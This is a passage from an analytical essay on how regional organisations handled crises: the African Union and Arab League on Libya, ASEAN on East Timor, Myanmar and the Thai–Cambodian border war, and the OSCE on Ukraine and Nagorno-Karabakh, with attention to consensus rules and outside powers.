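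The League also gained little control. Within days of the first air strikes its secretary-general, Amr Moussa, complained that the bombing differed from the aim of imposing a no-fly zone. He backed down the next day. The intervening states had to notify the League of their actions but did not need its permission, and the League had no way to withdraw the consent it had given.

### Whether the roadmap could have worked

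The best-known defence of the AU comes from Alex de Waal, the director of the World Peace Foundation, an American research institute. His *African roles in the Libyan conflict of 2011* (2013) calls the roadmap a credible and balanced option for a negotiated solution, and argues that France, Britain and the United States blocked its chances of success. He rejects the common view that the AU was trying to keep Gaddafi in power. Conley's *Libya in the African Context*, a summary of a seminar by the same foundation, adds that committee members were clear in private from early on that Gaddafi had to go, and that they obtained a tacit concession from him. De Waal thinks that African leaders, who had access to Gaddafi, and NATO, which had influence over the rebels, could have produced a settlement together, but nobody tried this.

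Much of this account rests on what AU officials told de Waal, and those officials had an interest in showing that their plan was sound. The account also does not resolve the rebels' main objection. They wanted Gaddafi gone, and a private understanding that he would eventually leave was of little use to them because they could not see it and did not trust the mediators.

The AU also had no means of making anyone comply. Gaddafi had already defied Resolution 1970, and a forty-minute telephone call from the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, had not changed his mind. On 17 March the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told the Security Council that it might have only hours left to act. The AU's committee was not due in Benghazi until four days later. A ceasefire would have needed monitors, but on 25 March the participants at the Addis Ababa meeting were still urging the AU and its partners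 to consider how to set up a monitoring mechanism.

AU members caused some of these weaknesses themselves. In replies to readers of *African Roles in the Libyan Conflict of 2011*, De Waal says that members should pay their dues, so that the AU depends less on outside money, notably from the European Union, and that they should coordinate better between the AU's Peace and Security Council and the UN Security Council. Not all members kept supporting the roadmap, either. Sudan, which had old grievances against Gaddafi, gave the rebels military supplies, training and intelligence, in tacit cooperation with NATO countries.

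Nothing in the roadmap could have stopped an assault on Benghazi in mid-March, so the case against it is strongest for that period. The case is weaker for the following months, when NATO's aircraft were protecting the city and the intervening states could have pressed the rebels to negotiate. Those states had instead committed themselves to Gaddafi's departure. Russia, China and South Africa complained that NATO was exceeding its mandate, although Bellamy and Williams find NATO's broad interpretation consistent with the wording of Resolution 1973.

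The committee kept working through the summer, and its presidents met in Pretoria on 26 June. According to Conley, by the time Gaddafi was considering giving up power, the rebels were preparing their final offensive on Tripoli and had little left to gain from a compromise. They overthrew him, and he was killed in October. Within the AU, South Africa and others accused Jean Ping of mishandling Libya, and in July 2012 he lost the chair of the Commission to a South African, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma.

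## ASEAN in East Timor, Myanmar and on the Thai–Cambodian border

In Libya, two regional organisations took different positions on the same crisis. ASEAN's record shows how one organisation responded to three kinds of crisis under much the same decision rule. In 1999 there was violence in East Timor, which was held by Indonesia, ASEAN's largest member. Since 2021 Myanmar's army has fought a civil war in defiance of a peace plan that its own commander helped to agree. In 2025 two members, Thailand and Cambodia, fought each other across their border.

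### Consultation, consensus and Article 20

For its first forty years ASEAN had no constitution and made decisions by custom. The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), in force since December 2008, wrote the custom down. Article 20 makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle of decision-making, and Article 2 commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs.

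If members cannot reach consensus, Article 20 also allows the summit of their heads of state or government to decide how to make the decision. Serious breaches of the Charter go to the summit too. The Charter sets no separate voting rule for the summit, and the leaders also work by consensus, so a government that has blocked a proposal among ministers can block it again among leaders, along with any motion to put it to a vote. The Charter does not require a member accused of a breach to abstain, and it has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. Every member must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

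ASEAN members can proceed without an objector only on economic matters. Under the "ASEAN Minus X" formula, some members may carry out an economic commitment while others wait, but ASEAN must agree by consensus to use it. Suggestions to extend the formula to other issues have so far failed, according to Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus*.

The chair, which rotates each year in the alphabetical order of the members' English names, has more freedom. Article 32 requires the chair to ensure an "effective and timely response" to crises, including by offering its good offices, which means helping the parties to talk. Under Article 23, the parties to a dispute can also ask the chair or ASEAN's secretary-general to mediate. Neither article requires the chair to wait for a collective decision. The chair can call presidents, fly to a capital or host talks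 if the parties will receive it, but it cannot give them orders.

### East Timor, 1999

Indonesia invaded the Portuguese colony of East Timor in 1975 and annexed it the following year. ASEAN's other members came to treat the territory as Indonesia's internal affair. In May 1999 Indonesia and Portugal agreed that the UN would hold a vote there on autonomy within Indonesia, and that the territory would become independent if voters rejected it. Indonesia kept responsibility for security. On 30 August 78.5 per cent voted against autonomy. Militias armed by the Indonesian army then killed hundreds of people, burned much of the territory and drove most of its inhabitants from their homes.

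ASEAN took no collective decision on the violence in East Timor. Indonesia could have blocked one but did not need to, because the other members did not press for one. Several faced separatist movements of their own, and all had an interest in the stability of Indonesia, which had over 200 million people and was still recovering from the Asian financial crisis. A majority vote might well have produced the same result, so it is hard to say how much of the inaction was due to the consensus rule.

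Pressure on Indonesia grew as the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a trade forum, prepared to meet in Auckland, New Zealand, on 12 September. APEC, like ASEAN, works by consensus, and Indonesia was a member. But with so many governments in one city, their foreign ministers could hold a special meeting on East Timor outside the forum's agenda. President Clinton suspended US military ties with Indonesia, and the International Monetary Fund, which Indonesia depended on for loans, postponed a planned visit. On 12 September Indonesia's president, B. J. Habibie, announced that he would accept an international force.

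His consent was essential because Australia, though ready to lead a force, would not send one without Indonesia's agreement and a Security Council mandate. Three days later the Council authorised the force in response to Indonesia's request (UN Security Council, *Resolution 1264 (1999)*, 1999). The vote was unanimous. The force could take "all necessary measures" to restore peace and security, protect the UN mission already there and help deliver aid (United Nations, 1999).

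The resolution also set out how the force's mission would end, which the Arab League's request on Libya did not. A UN peacekeeping operation would replace the force, and the UN Security Council asked the secretary-general to plan a transitional administration. The force's commanders had to send their first report within 14 days. The Council's *UN Resolution 1264 (1999)* underlined Indonesia's continuing responsibility for security in the interim, which left Indonesia some formal standing. On 25 October the Council created the UN administration and called for it to take over from the force as early as possible (United Nations, 1999), and the handover took place in February 2000.

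The International Force East Timor (INTERFET) landed on 20 September under an Australian general, with Australia supplying the largest contingent. Thailand provided the deputy commander, and the Philippines, Singapore and Malaysia also sent personnel. Each joined as an individual state. Japan gave about $100 million to a trust fund that helped poorer contributors take part. Thailand chaired ASEAN that year, and its foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, went to Jakarta to talk to Habibie and encouraged other members to contribute.

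This bypassed ASEAN, though only mildly, because Indonesia had asked for the force, under heavy pressure, and four other members served in it. East Timor, now Timor-Leste, became ASEAN's eleventh member in October 2025.

### The Five-Point Consensus on Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, arrested the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, and shot at protesters. ASEAN's leaders met in Jakarta on 24 April. Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the junta, attended, but none of the other parties to the conflict did, according to a peace-agreements database's entry on the statement by ASEAN (2021).

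The leaders agreed on what became known as the Five-Point Consensus, set out in the chairman's statement from ASEAN (2021):

1. Violence would cease immediately.
2. All parties would begin a dialogue to seek a peaceful solution.
3. A special envoy of the chair would mediate.
4. ASEAN would provide aid through the AHA Centre, its disaster-relief agency.
5. The envoy would visit Myanmar and meet all parties.

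The text contains no deadlines, monitors or penalties, and it does not mention political prisoners. The accompanying statement records only that the leaders "heard calls" for the prisoners' release, the kind of wording negotiators choose when a participant would object to anything stronger.

Within days the junta said it would consider ASEAN's suggestions once the country was stable. Brunei, the chair in 2021, did not appoint an envoy until August. The envoy cancelled his visit in October because the army would not let him see Aung San Suu Kyi.

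That month the foreign ministers discussed whom to invite from Myanmar to the coming summit. Some members wanted to keep Min Aung Hlaing out and others wanted to give Myanmar more time. Brunei announced that there was no consensus for a political representative to attend and invited a non-political one instead. Myanmar objected strongly, which would ordinarily have been enough to block a decision against it. But the ministers treated the invitation as the decision that needed consensus, so the governments that did not want the general there could block it. If the chair had asked for consensus to exclude him, it would probably have had to let him in.

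With Myanmar's leaders absent, the others could criticise them more freely. At a summit in Phnom Penh in November 2022, the leaders reviewed the plan after considering Articles 7 and 20 of the Charter, which cover the summit's powers and serious breaches (ASEAN, 2022). According to Fulcrum's *Reviewing the Review*, the review showed "more steel in the spine" than before and was better than an earlier leaked draft.

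In *Myanmar rejects the ASEAN Leaders' Review and Decision* (2022), the junta's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that the ASEAN chair had invited only a non-political representative from Myanmar because "some" members demanded it. The ministry argued that this broke Article 5 of the ASEAN Charter, which gives all members equal rights. The argument has some force, since the Charter has no procedure for suspension, but Article 20 lets the summit decide on serious breaches, without saying what it may decide.

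In September 2023, ASEAN's leaders extended the exclusion to the chair by giving Myanmar's 2026 turn to the Philippines. The decisions ASEAN has been able to enforce are those about its own meetings. Indonesia, which held the chair in 2023, had well over a hundred contacts with the parties to the war but did not obtain a ceasefire.

### The Security Council and China

The Security Council left the lead on Myanmar with ASEAN, whereas in Yugoslavia the European Community had turned to the Council for peacekeepers. The Council adopted Resolution 2669 on 21 December 2022 by twelve votes to none, with China, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded an end to the violence, urged the army to release Aung San Suu Kyi and other prisoners, and called for the parties to carry out ASEAN's Five-Point Consensus, but it imposed no sanctions. All the Council's members could at least tolerate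 ASEAN's plan. The plan may also have given some of them a reason to do no more, as the gatekeeper argument of Bellamy and Williams would predict.

China then arranged ceasefires of its own. In October 2023 three ethnic armed groups attacked the army in northern Shan State, along the Chinese border, and captured towns and trade routes. China had ties to both the groups and the junta, and brought the two sides together in Kunming, China, where they agreed to a truce in January 2024. Fighting had resumed by June. In August one of the groups captured Lashio, the largest town in the area and the seat of a regional army command. China closed border crossings and cut off supplies. The group signed a new truce in January 2025 and returned Lashio to the army that April, with Chinese monitors present.

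China could close a border the armed groups depended on, and ASEAN had no comparable leverage. But China was pursuing its own interests, trade and a quiet border. The truces covered only certain groups in part of the country and left the army free to fight elsewhere. China bypassed ASEAN in northern Shan State, and no outside power took charge in the rest of the country. ASEAN had written the terms, and other governments still referred to them, but it did not get them carried out, so it does not count as having kept control.

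### Myanmar after the elections

In October 2025 the leaders again found a "lack of substantive progress". ASEAN (2025) also insisted that the violence must end and a political dialogue must take place before the elections Myanmar was planning. Myanmar held the elections anyway, in three phases, and Min Aung Hlaing became civilian president in 2026. Monitors called the elections a charade (The Straits Times, 2026, *ASEAN seeks ‘calibrated engagement’ with Myanmar*). In May 2026 the leaders reported "minimal progress" on the plan (Yang, 2026, *ASEAN reaffirms Five-Point Consensus*).

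At their Manila summit on 15 November 2026, ASEAN's leaders renewed the bar on Myanmar's political leaders attending summits and foreign ministers' meetings. For the first time since the elections, they also said that ASEAN may gradually restore Myanmar's full representation if it makes "sustained and concrete progress" on the plan, according to The Tribune's *ASEAN upholds non-political bar on Myanmar, offers phased return* (2026). The article mentions no benchmarks or dates. Myanmar's officials can still attend ASEAN's other ministerial bodies at every level.

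ASEAN's envoy, Philippine foreign secretary Theresa Lazaro, visited Myanmar's capital in January and October 2026 and held informal talks with ethnic armed organisations in Thailand in July. In late October, an AHA Centre mission began a month of aid deliveries to more than 11,000 households, including some in four priority townships that ASEAN's aid had not reached before. The deliveries are small for a national war, but in five years the plan's fourth point, humanitarian aid, has come closer to fulfilment than its first, an end to the violence.

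The members disagree about what to do next. Thailand, which has a long border with Myanmar, is leading the effort to normalise relations, and the summit adopted its phrase "calibrated engagement". The Thai foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, told AFP that ASEAN needed someone at the table who could speak for Myanmar. Analysts cited by The Straits Times think Singapore, which will chair ASEAN in 2027, opposes normal ties. Thailand will take over as chair in 2028, so Myanmar's government may expect better terms if it waits two years than if it carries out the plan now.

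### The five-day war of July 2025

Thailand and Cambodia have disputed parts of their 817-kilometre border for more than a century. In May 2025 a skirmish killed a Cambodian soldier, and on 24 July the two armies went to war. Five days of fighting killed at least 48 people and displaced 300,000, according to Dawn's *Thailand and Cambodia sign truce to halt fierce border conflict*.

Malaysia chaired ASEAN, and its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, proposed a ceasefire on the first day, but the fighting continued. Thailand preferred to deal with Cambodia directly, while Cambodia asked for a UN Security Council meeting. On 26 July President Trump phoned both governments and said the United States would not conclude a trade deal with either while they fought. Both faced a 36 per cent American tariff from 1 August.

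The Thai and Cambodian leaders met at Anwar's official residence on 28 July, with the American and Chinese ambassadors present, and agreed to an unconditional ceasefire from midnight. Their joint statement named the United States as co-organiser of the meeting and acknowledged China's active participation. A few days later the United States set its tariff on goods from both countries at 19 per cent. Malaysia later hosted talks between Thai and Cambodian defence officials and led a first group of observers from ASEAN countries.

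The two prime ministers signed a fuller accord in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October, during the ASEAN summit, and Trump and Anwar signed as witnesses. Both countries agreed to withdraw heavy weapons, cooperate on clearing mines and admit ASEAN observers, and Thailand agreed to release 18 captured Cambodian soldiers. Thailand suspended the accord two weeks later, after a landmine injured Thai soldiers.

### The second ceasefire

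Heavy fighting resumed in early December. On 12 December Trump announced that both prime ministers had agreed to stop firing that evening and return to the accord, as Observador's *Trump anuncia renovar de tréguas entre Tailândia e Camboja* (2025) reported. But the fighting continued and spread from the forests near Laos to the coast, and neither Trump nor Anwar could obtain another truce.

ASEAN's foreign ministers held a special meeting in Kuala Lumpur on 22 December. Thai and Cambodian officials then negotiated for three days at a border checkpoint, where their defence ministers signed a ceasefire on 27 December. Under its terms, both armies would stay where they were, displaced people would go home, and Thailand would return the 18 soldiers if the truce held for 72 hours. ASEAN observers would monitor the ceasefire, and the two defence ministries would stay in direct contact. The two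 countries left the border itself to existing bilateral talks.

Estimates of the death toll differ widely. Dawn's first report gives at least 101. Dawn's *Thailand, Cambodia agree to truce after weeks of clashes* gives at least 47, the sum of the 26 Thai deaths and 21 Cambodian civilian deaths that the governments had acknowledged. Cambodia reported no military deaths, so 47 is almost certainly too low.

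The truce nearly failed at once. The Thai army claimed that more than 250 drones had crossed from Cambodia the following night and said it might reconsider releasing the soldiers, according to Népszava's *Thaiföld szerint Kambodzsa megsértette a friss tűzszüneti megállapodást* (2025), which cited the BBC. Thailand released the soldiers on 31 December.

Thailand and Cambodia still had no settlement in late 2026. In May ASEAN's secretary-general listed the border tensions among the region's challenges (VietnamPlus' *ASEAN leaders chart course for a more resilient region at 48th summit*). At the end of August a Thai air force officer said troops should remain in the agreed positions and that Thailand had never changed the situation on the ground. Cambodia's information minister replied that a ceasefire could not draw a new border (CEN's *បទឈប់បាញ់មិនអាចគូសព្រំដែនថ្មីទេ*, 2026). ASEAN's observers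 were still inspecting the border in early November (Hernández Solano's *Observadores de Asean verifican frontera tailandesa-camboyana*, 2026). Later that month Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, said Trump had told him over dinner that he was willing to keep supporting a peaceful solution (The Star's *Cambodian PM Manet shares Trump’s pledge for continued US support*, 2026).

### Anwar's mediation and Trump's tariffs

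Credit for the July ceasefire is disputed. Trump has claimed it for himself, "with the help of" Anwar, and Hun Manet nominated Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize. Observador attributes the truce to direct pressure from Washington, while Dawn's first report says Trump and Anwar both helped broker it.

The timing suggests that Trump's intervention had more effect than Anwar's. Anwar had made his proposal two days before Trump's calls, and the fighting had continued. The parties met two days after the calls, four days before the tariff deadline. Both countries export a great deal to the United States, so Trump could threaten their economies in a way that Malaysia could not.

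But the parties also needed a plan for a ceasefire, somewhere to meet and observers whom both would accept, and the American threat to withhold trade provided none of these. Thailand disliked outside mediation, so it probably found an invitation from a neighbouring government easier to accept than a summons from Washington. The American threat seems to explain why the parties stopped fighting when they did, and the chair's work explains much of the form the ceasefire took. It is hard to say more without the two governments' own records.

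The events of December make it hard to give one man all the credit. Trump intervened again and failed, perhaps because the United States had already set its tariffs and had less to offer or threaten. Anwar failed too. After ASEAN met, talks between the two countries' defence ministers produced the agreement that finally held. Népszava reported that both China and the United States gave diplomatic support. By then the war had lasted 20 days, and both sides may have had enough.

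ASEAN therefore had only partial control of the response throughout. Its chair started the mediation in July and its observers stayed, but the two governments decided whether to stop fighting, and the United States put the strongest outside pressure on them.

### A chair for one year

In each crisis the chair acted without a decision from the full membership. Thailand sought contributors for INTERFET, Brunei ruled on the invitation to Myanmar, and Malaysia offered to mediate within hours of the first shots. A body that decides by consensus benefits considerably from having one official who can act before its members agree.

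The weakness of the ASEAN chair is that it passes to the next country in alphabetical order every twelve months. ASEAN's envoy to Myanmar has changed with the chair, so each envoy has had to start again with the same generals. In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders noted that senior officials were considering a longer-term envoy, and in November 2026 they directed senior officials to explore the idea.

The next chair may also have a stake in the crisis. Cambodia's Hun Sen, the chair in 2022, visited Min Aung Hlaing that January, while other members were trying to isolate him. If the Thai–Cambodian border war had broken out in 2028, Thailand would have been the chair responsible for a timely response. The Charter does not oblige a chair to step aside when it is a party to the dispute, although the parties can ask the secretary-general to mediate instead.

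| | East Timor, 1999 | Myanmar, 2021–2026 | Thai–Cambodian border, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who took charge first?** | The UN ran the vote, while Indonesia kept responsibility for security | ASEAN, with the Five-Point Consensus | Malaysia, as chair, proposed a ceasefire on the first day |
| **Where did the members disagree?** | They never put the question to a collective decision | Over whether to isolate or engage Myanmar's rulers | Over territory, blame and the need for outside mediation |
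| **Who set the terms?** | The Security Council, with Indonesia's consent | ASEAN for the national plan, China for truces in northern Shan State | The two governments, with Malaysia, the United States and China involved in July |
| **Whose money, troops or means?** | Mainly Australia's, with troops from four ASEAN states among others and Japanese money | ASEAN's relief agency and its donors; China's control of border crossings | American trade pressure, Malaysian hosting and ASEAN observers |
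| **What was left to the body?** | No collective role | The envoy, some aid and the seats at its own meetings | Monitoring and a place for ministers to meet |

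## The OSCE in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh

The OSCE has had to respond to crises in which one party was a great power. Russia and Ukraine are both among its 57 participating states. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, backed an armed uprising in the eastern region of Donbas, and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia could block any proposed response to the war. Russia agreed to international monitors in 2014 and ended their mission in 2022. In the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, Russia was one of three official mediators but arranged a ceasefire without the other two.

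### Consensus minus one

The OSCE began in 1973 as a Cold War negotiation, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), and took its present name in 1995. Its members were already looking for ways around a single objector in 1983, when Malta alone held up the final document of a conference in Madrid. The other 34 states considered endorsing the text in separate national statements, which would have left the consensus rule formally intact, but Malta gave way. *A Contested Consensus Rule* (Zagorski, 2022), written by a Russian scholar in the early years of the Ukraine conflict, describes the episode.

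The break-up of Yugoslavia led ministers to create the "consensus minus one" exception in the Prague Document, which the CSCE (1992) adopted in January. The exception lets members act without the offending state's consent, but only through political declarations or other political steps, all of which must apply outside that state's territory. Members can therefore condemn a government or take away its seat, but cannot use the exception to send monitors into its country.

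The members have used the new formula only once, to suspend Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. In a protest circulated at the UN, Yugoslavia said the formula deprived it of a say in decisions about crises on its own territory. The members planned to review the suspension by October 1992, but Yugoslavia did not return until November 2000, according to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*. The war in Bosnia continued for three years after the suspension.

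The exception removes only one objector, so using it against Russia would require the agreement of all 56 other states, including Belarus, which let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory in 2022. The OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly has suggested a looser rule, "approximate consensus". The Helsinki Commission describes it as agreement among at least 90 per cent of the states, which must together also provide 90 per cent of the budget. That would take 52 of the 57 states. Zagorski asks whether the outvoted states would have to help pay, and whether a mission could enter a country that had not consented to it.

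### The Moscow Mechanism

Under the Moscow Mechanism, agreed in 1991, a minority of states can start an expert investigation into human rights. According to Zagorski, this usually takes one state with the support of five others. The CSCE's Moscow Document requires nine supporters when the requesting state sees a "particularly serious threat" in another country. The experts establish facts and write a report, but they cannot give orders. The state under investigation can refuse to cooperate, as Turkmenistan did in 2002 and Belarus in 2011.

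On 3 March 2022, a week after the full-scale invasion began, 45 states invoked the Moscow Mechanism in consultation with Ukraine. On 13 April, three experts presented a report on war crimes and other violations (OSCE, 2022). In July 2025, 41 states asked for an inquiry into Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners of war, and the OSCE received the report two months later (OSCE, 2025). In May 2026, 41 states requested another inquiry, into the militarisation and indoctrination of Ukrainian children, according to ODIHR's *Ukraine appoints three experts following the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026). This was the sixth time the mechanism had been used concerning Russia since the full-scale invasion, according to Crimea Platform's *Experts of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism visited the Mission* (2026).

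The Security and Human Rights Monitor notes that these inquiries once aimed to resolve violations through dialogue and now mostly document abuses for national and international courts. A court can use such a report years later, whether or not Russia has answered it.

### The monitors of 2014

Ukraine asked for OSCE monitors in March 2014, and the members took three weeks to agree. In the meantime, 30 states sent 56 unarmed military and civilian personnel under the Vienna Document, an OSCE agreement on military transparency that let Ukraine invite them without the other members' approval. In *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, Neukirch (2015) gives an insider's account of what followed.

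On 21 March the Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular decision-making body, approved a Special Monitoring Mission of 100 civilians, which could grow to 500. *Permanent Council Decision No. 1117* (OSCE, 2014) said the mission would work "throughout the country". It did not say whether the country included Crimea, which Russia had annexed that week, and it listed no places there for monitors. Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Russia each attached an interpretative statement to the decision.

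The organisation moved quickly once its members had agreed. An advance team was at work in Kyiv the next morning, and the mission had its 100 monitors within a month. OSCE staff had drawn up the plans during the negotiations, and they borrowed people and vehicles from other field missions. The organisation had no approved budget for 2014, so it paid for the first month out of a contingency fund and past savings.

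### What the monitors could see

The mission's job was to report on security, establish the facts about particular incidents and help people on the ground talk to each other. By 2016 it had about 1,300 members and a budget of almost 99 million euros, and was using drones, thermal cameras and satellite images. It arranged local ceasefires so that crews could repair water, gas and power lines, according to Peško's *The OSCE's Engagement in Response to the Crisis in Ukraine*, which draws on the mission's own input.

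The monitors could not stop the violations they reported. Their daily reports showed that the parties broke a 2015 agreement on withdrawing tanks and artillery more often than they kept it. In the last quarter of 2016, the monitors faced almost 500 restrictions on their movement, on both sides of the front line.

The OSCE monitors had little access to Ukraine's border with Russia, where observers might have settled whether Russia was sending weapons to the armed groups. Ukraine had lost control of a stretch of that border in June 2014, and the monitors got only short, tightly controlled visits. Restrictions were even tighter at the boundary between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine. Russia invited a separate OSCE mission to watch two border crossing points from the Russian side. Peško reports that repeated attempts to extend that mission all failed for lack of consensus. He does not name the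 objectors, but observers could not have worked on Russian soil without Russia's permission.

### The Normandy group and the Minsk agreements

The Permanent Council decided the size of the mission, but other groups negotiated the peace terms. In April 2014 the European Union, the United States, Ukraine and Russia met in Geneva and gave the monitors a leading role in calming eastern Ukraine. From June the main group was the Normandy Format (Germany, France, Russia and Ukraine). In July its foreign ministers called for a ceasefire that the OSCE mission would monitor.

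A Trilateral Contact Group of Ukraine, Russia and an OSCE representative negotiated the details. Its talks produced the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, which provided for a ceasefire, the withdrawal of heavy weapons and a political settlement. In March 2015 the Permanent Council raised the mission's limit to 1,000 monitors to handle the work the agreements had created.

The Normandy governments led the bargaining and the OSCE then helped carry out the result, so this was a case of ratification. But the OSCE was in a better position than the European Union had been in the Contact Group of 1994, because an OSCE representative guided the trilateral talks.

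### Russia ends the mission

The mission's mandate needed regular renewal, and each renewal gave every member a chance to bargain. On 26 March 2021, Ukraine complained that some states were blocking the extension. The Permanent Council agreed to it only on 31 March, the day the mandate ran out (Ukrinform's *Ukraine welcomes extension of OSCE SMM's mandate* (2021)).

A year later there was no agreement, and on 28 April 2022 the chair, Polish foreign minister Zbigniew Rau, announced the mission's closure, saying that Russia's position had left "no choice" (OSCE, 2022). The OSCE was also pressing for the release of the mission's detained Ukrainian staff. Russia also refused to renew the OSCE's Project Co-ordinator in Ukraine, an office that had worked there for 23 years (Ukrinform, *OSCE suspends projects in Ukraine due to Russia's veto*).

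The Russian Mission to the OSCE (2022) gave a different explanation. It said both operations had failed to carry out their mandates, and accused the monitors of demanding that the authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk declare loyalty to Kyiv. This does not explain the timing well, because Russia had let the mission continue for eight years, most recently in March 2021, and the change since then was its invasion of Ukraine.

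Some members then worked around the veto. On 1 November 2022 they launched a Support Programme for Ukraine. They paid for it themselves, and the OSCE's secretariat ran it. The OSCE's *New donor-funded Support Programme for Ukraine* (2022) says the programme aimed to help civilians affected by the war and to support Ukrainian institutions and civil society. Russia objected that the Permanent Council had never approved the programme, that only a dozen states were paying for it, and that its projects copied those of the office Russia had just closed. The projects were largely the same, because the programme was meant to continue that office's work. A Ukrainian diplomat told the Security and Human Rights Monitor that the programme showed Moscow that "blackmail does not work".

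The donors had bypassed the Permanent Council by working through the organisation's own staff. The programme was still running in 2026, but it replaced only the project work, and nobody replaced the ceasefire monitors.

### The case for giving Russia a veto

Defenders of consensus can point to March 2014, when the OSCE agreed to send monitors to Ukraine. By Zagorski's count, EU and NATO members and associated countries made up almost 70 per cent of the OSCE, so Russia expected to lose any majority vote. Russia had also long insisted that OSCE crisis management needed the consent of every party involved. Without a veto, it would probably not have accepted the monitors, and a mission approved over its objection might have been confined to territory Ukraine controlled. Adam Kobieracki, the acting chief monitor, credited the agreement to every state's willingness to compromise (Ukraine Crisis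 Media Center's *Adam Kobieracki* (2014)).

The events of that spring give this argument some support. The Vienna Document inspectors showed that observers could enter Ukraine without a consensus. But on 25 April an armed group in Sloviansk took one of their teams hostage, and the monitoring mission had the local contacts to help free them. Its staff travelled to Sloviansk almost daily until the release on 3 May. Consensus gave the mission only limited protection, however. At the end of May, armed groups abducted eight of its own monitors and held them for about a month.

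Russia also got a lot in return for its consent. The mission had no posts in Crimea and little access to the border, and Russia kept the power to end it. The argument from 2014 is a good reason to require consensus to start a mission, but a weaker reason to require it again at every renewal. The members could have agreed at the start that the mission would continue until they decided by consensus to close it, though Russia might have refused. Even under those terms, monitors in 2022 would have needed Russian permission to work behind Russian lines.

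Zagorski would rather give OSCE institutions more independence than change the voting rule. The OSCE's offices for election observation, media freedom and national minorities already don't need consensus for each action. But he concedes that the members would have to create any new offices by consensus.

### American envoys in late 2026

The United States now leads the ceasefire diplomacy. In November 2026 President Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, mediated two days of talks between Russian and Ukrainian delegations in Abu Dhabi, the first direct talks in nine months. The talks produced an agreement to exchange prisoners but no breakthrough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. envoys meet with Putin in Moscow on Ukraine talks* (2026). The envoys then briefed Vladimir Putin in Moscow on 12 November and left to see Volodymyr Zelensky in Dublin.

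Russia had pulled out of a round of talks planned for early October and has repeatedly rejected a ceasefire, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Trump's envoys warn Russia that time is running out* (2026). The United States and Zelensky want Europe to appoint one negotiator, but Russia does not want European governments in the direct talks because they finance and supply Ukraine's army. The OSCE is not mediating, and if the talks succeed, its monitors could return only with Russia's agreement.

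### The Minsk Group and the ceasefire of 2020

Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan, as the Soviet Union collapsed. The CSCE took up the conflict at the same Prague meeting that created consensus minus one. The session was nearly over when a British delegate pointed out that two new members were at war, according to the writer Thomas de Waal, cited in JAMnews' *OSCE Minsk Group disbanded*. The members agreed to hold a peace conference in Minsk. The conference never met, but the countries due to attend became known as the Minsk Group.

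The OSCE Minsk Group's three co-chairs, Russia, the United States and France, mediated the Nagorno-Karabakh talks. Vladimir Kazimirov, a Russian diplomat who wrote a book on the talks, stressed that the mandate belonged to these countries and not to the group. The OSCE had in effect handed the negotiations to three powerful members. They drafted several settlements after a ceasefire in 1994. In 2007 they offered a page and a half of principles, under which a future referendum would decide the region's status. None of these proposals produced a peace agreement.

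War broke out again in September 2020. The co-chairs held their last meeting with the Armenian and Azerbaijani foreign ministers in Geneva on 30 October. On 9 November Russia brokered a ceasefire with the two countries' leaders. Azerbaijan kept the land it had captured and regained further districts, and Russia sent nearly 2,000 peacekeepers. France and the United States, the other two co-chairs, were not parties to the deal, so Russia had bypassed them and the rest of the OSCE.

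The co-chairs of the OSCE Minsk Group stopped working together after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh by force while Russian peacekeepers were still there, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

### The Washington meeting and the group's closure

The next settlement came from the United States. On 8 August 2025 President Trump hosted President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan and Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan of Armenia. The Azerbaijani and Armenian foreign ministers initialled a peace agreement and signed a joint appeal to the OSCE to close the Minsk Group and its related structures. Aliyev and Pashinyan called on every OSCE state to agree to the closure.

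Azerbaijan had made the closure a condition of peace. Pashinyan had said he would accept it only after both sides signed the peace agreement, because "we should not put the cart before the horse". He dropped that requirement in Washington. Russia and France supported the appeal, and on 1 September the OSCE's foreign ministers approved the closure through a silence procedure. The OSCE (2025) decision declared the structures "no longer relevant". Armenia added a statement that it looked forward to the signing and ratification of the peace agreement. The OSCE finished closing the structures on 30 November (*OSCE Minsk Group officially terminated* (2025)).

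All 57 states had consented, but the terms came from Washington, so the OSCE was again ratifying a decision made elsewhere. ANC-International, an Armenian diaspora organisation, argued that Armenia had joined the appeal under the threat and use of force (The Armenian Weekly's *ANC-International statement on the closure of the OSCE Minsk Process* (2025)). Artak Beglaryan, a former official in Nagorno-Karabakh, objected that foreign ministers could not abolish a group that a summit had created. He also said that the region's status and its people's right to return remained unresolved.

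A year later the peace agreement had been initialled but still not signed. In the Armenian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the United States of America, the Republic of Armenia* (2026), the three governments reported a stable border and close to 60,000 tons of goods carried to and from Armenia through Azerbaijan. They presented the Minsk Group's closure as recognition that the era of unresolved conflict was over. These governments had made the deal, so they had a strong interest in describing it favourably.

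### Observers and mediators

The OSCE lost control of the negotiations in both conflicts, but its monitors in Ukraine remained useful for years afterwards. The governments that met in Geneva, Berlin and Minsk all gave the monitors work because they needed someone to check whether the parties were complying. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the OSCE's Minsk Group existed only to mediate, so it had little left to do once Armenia and Azerbaijan were negotiating elsewhere.

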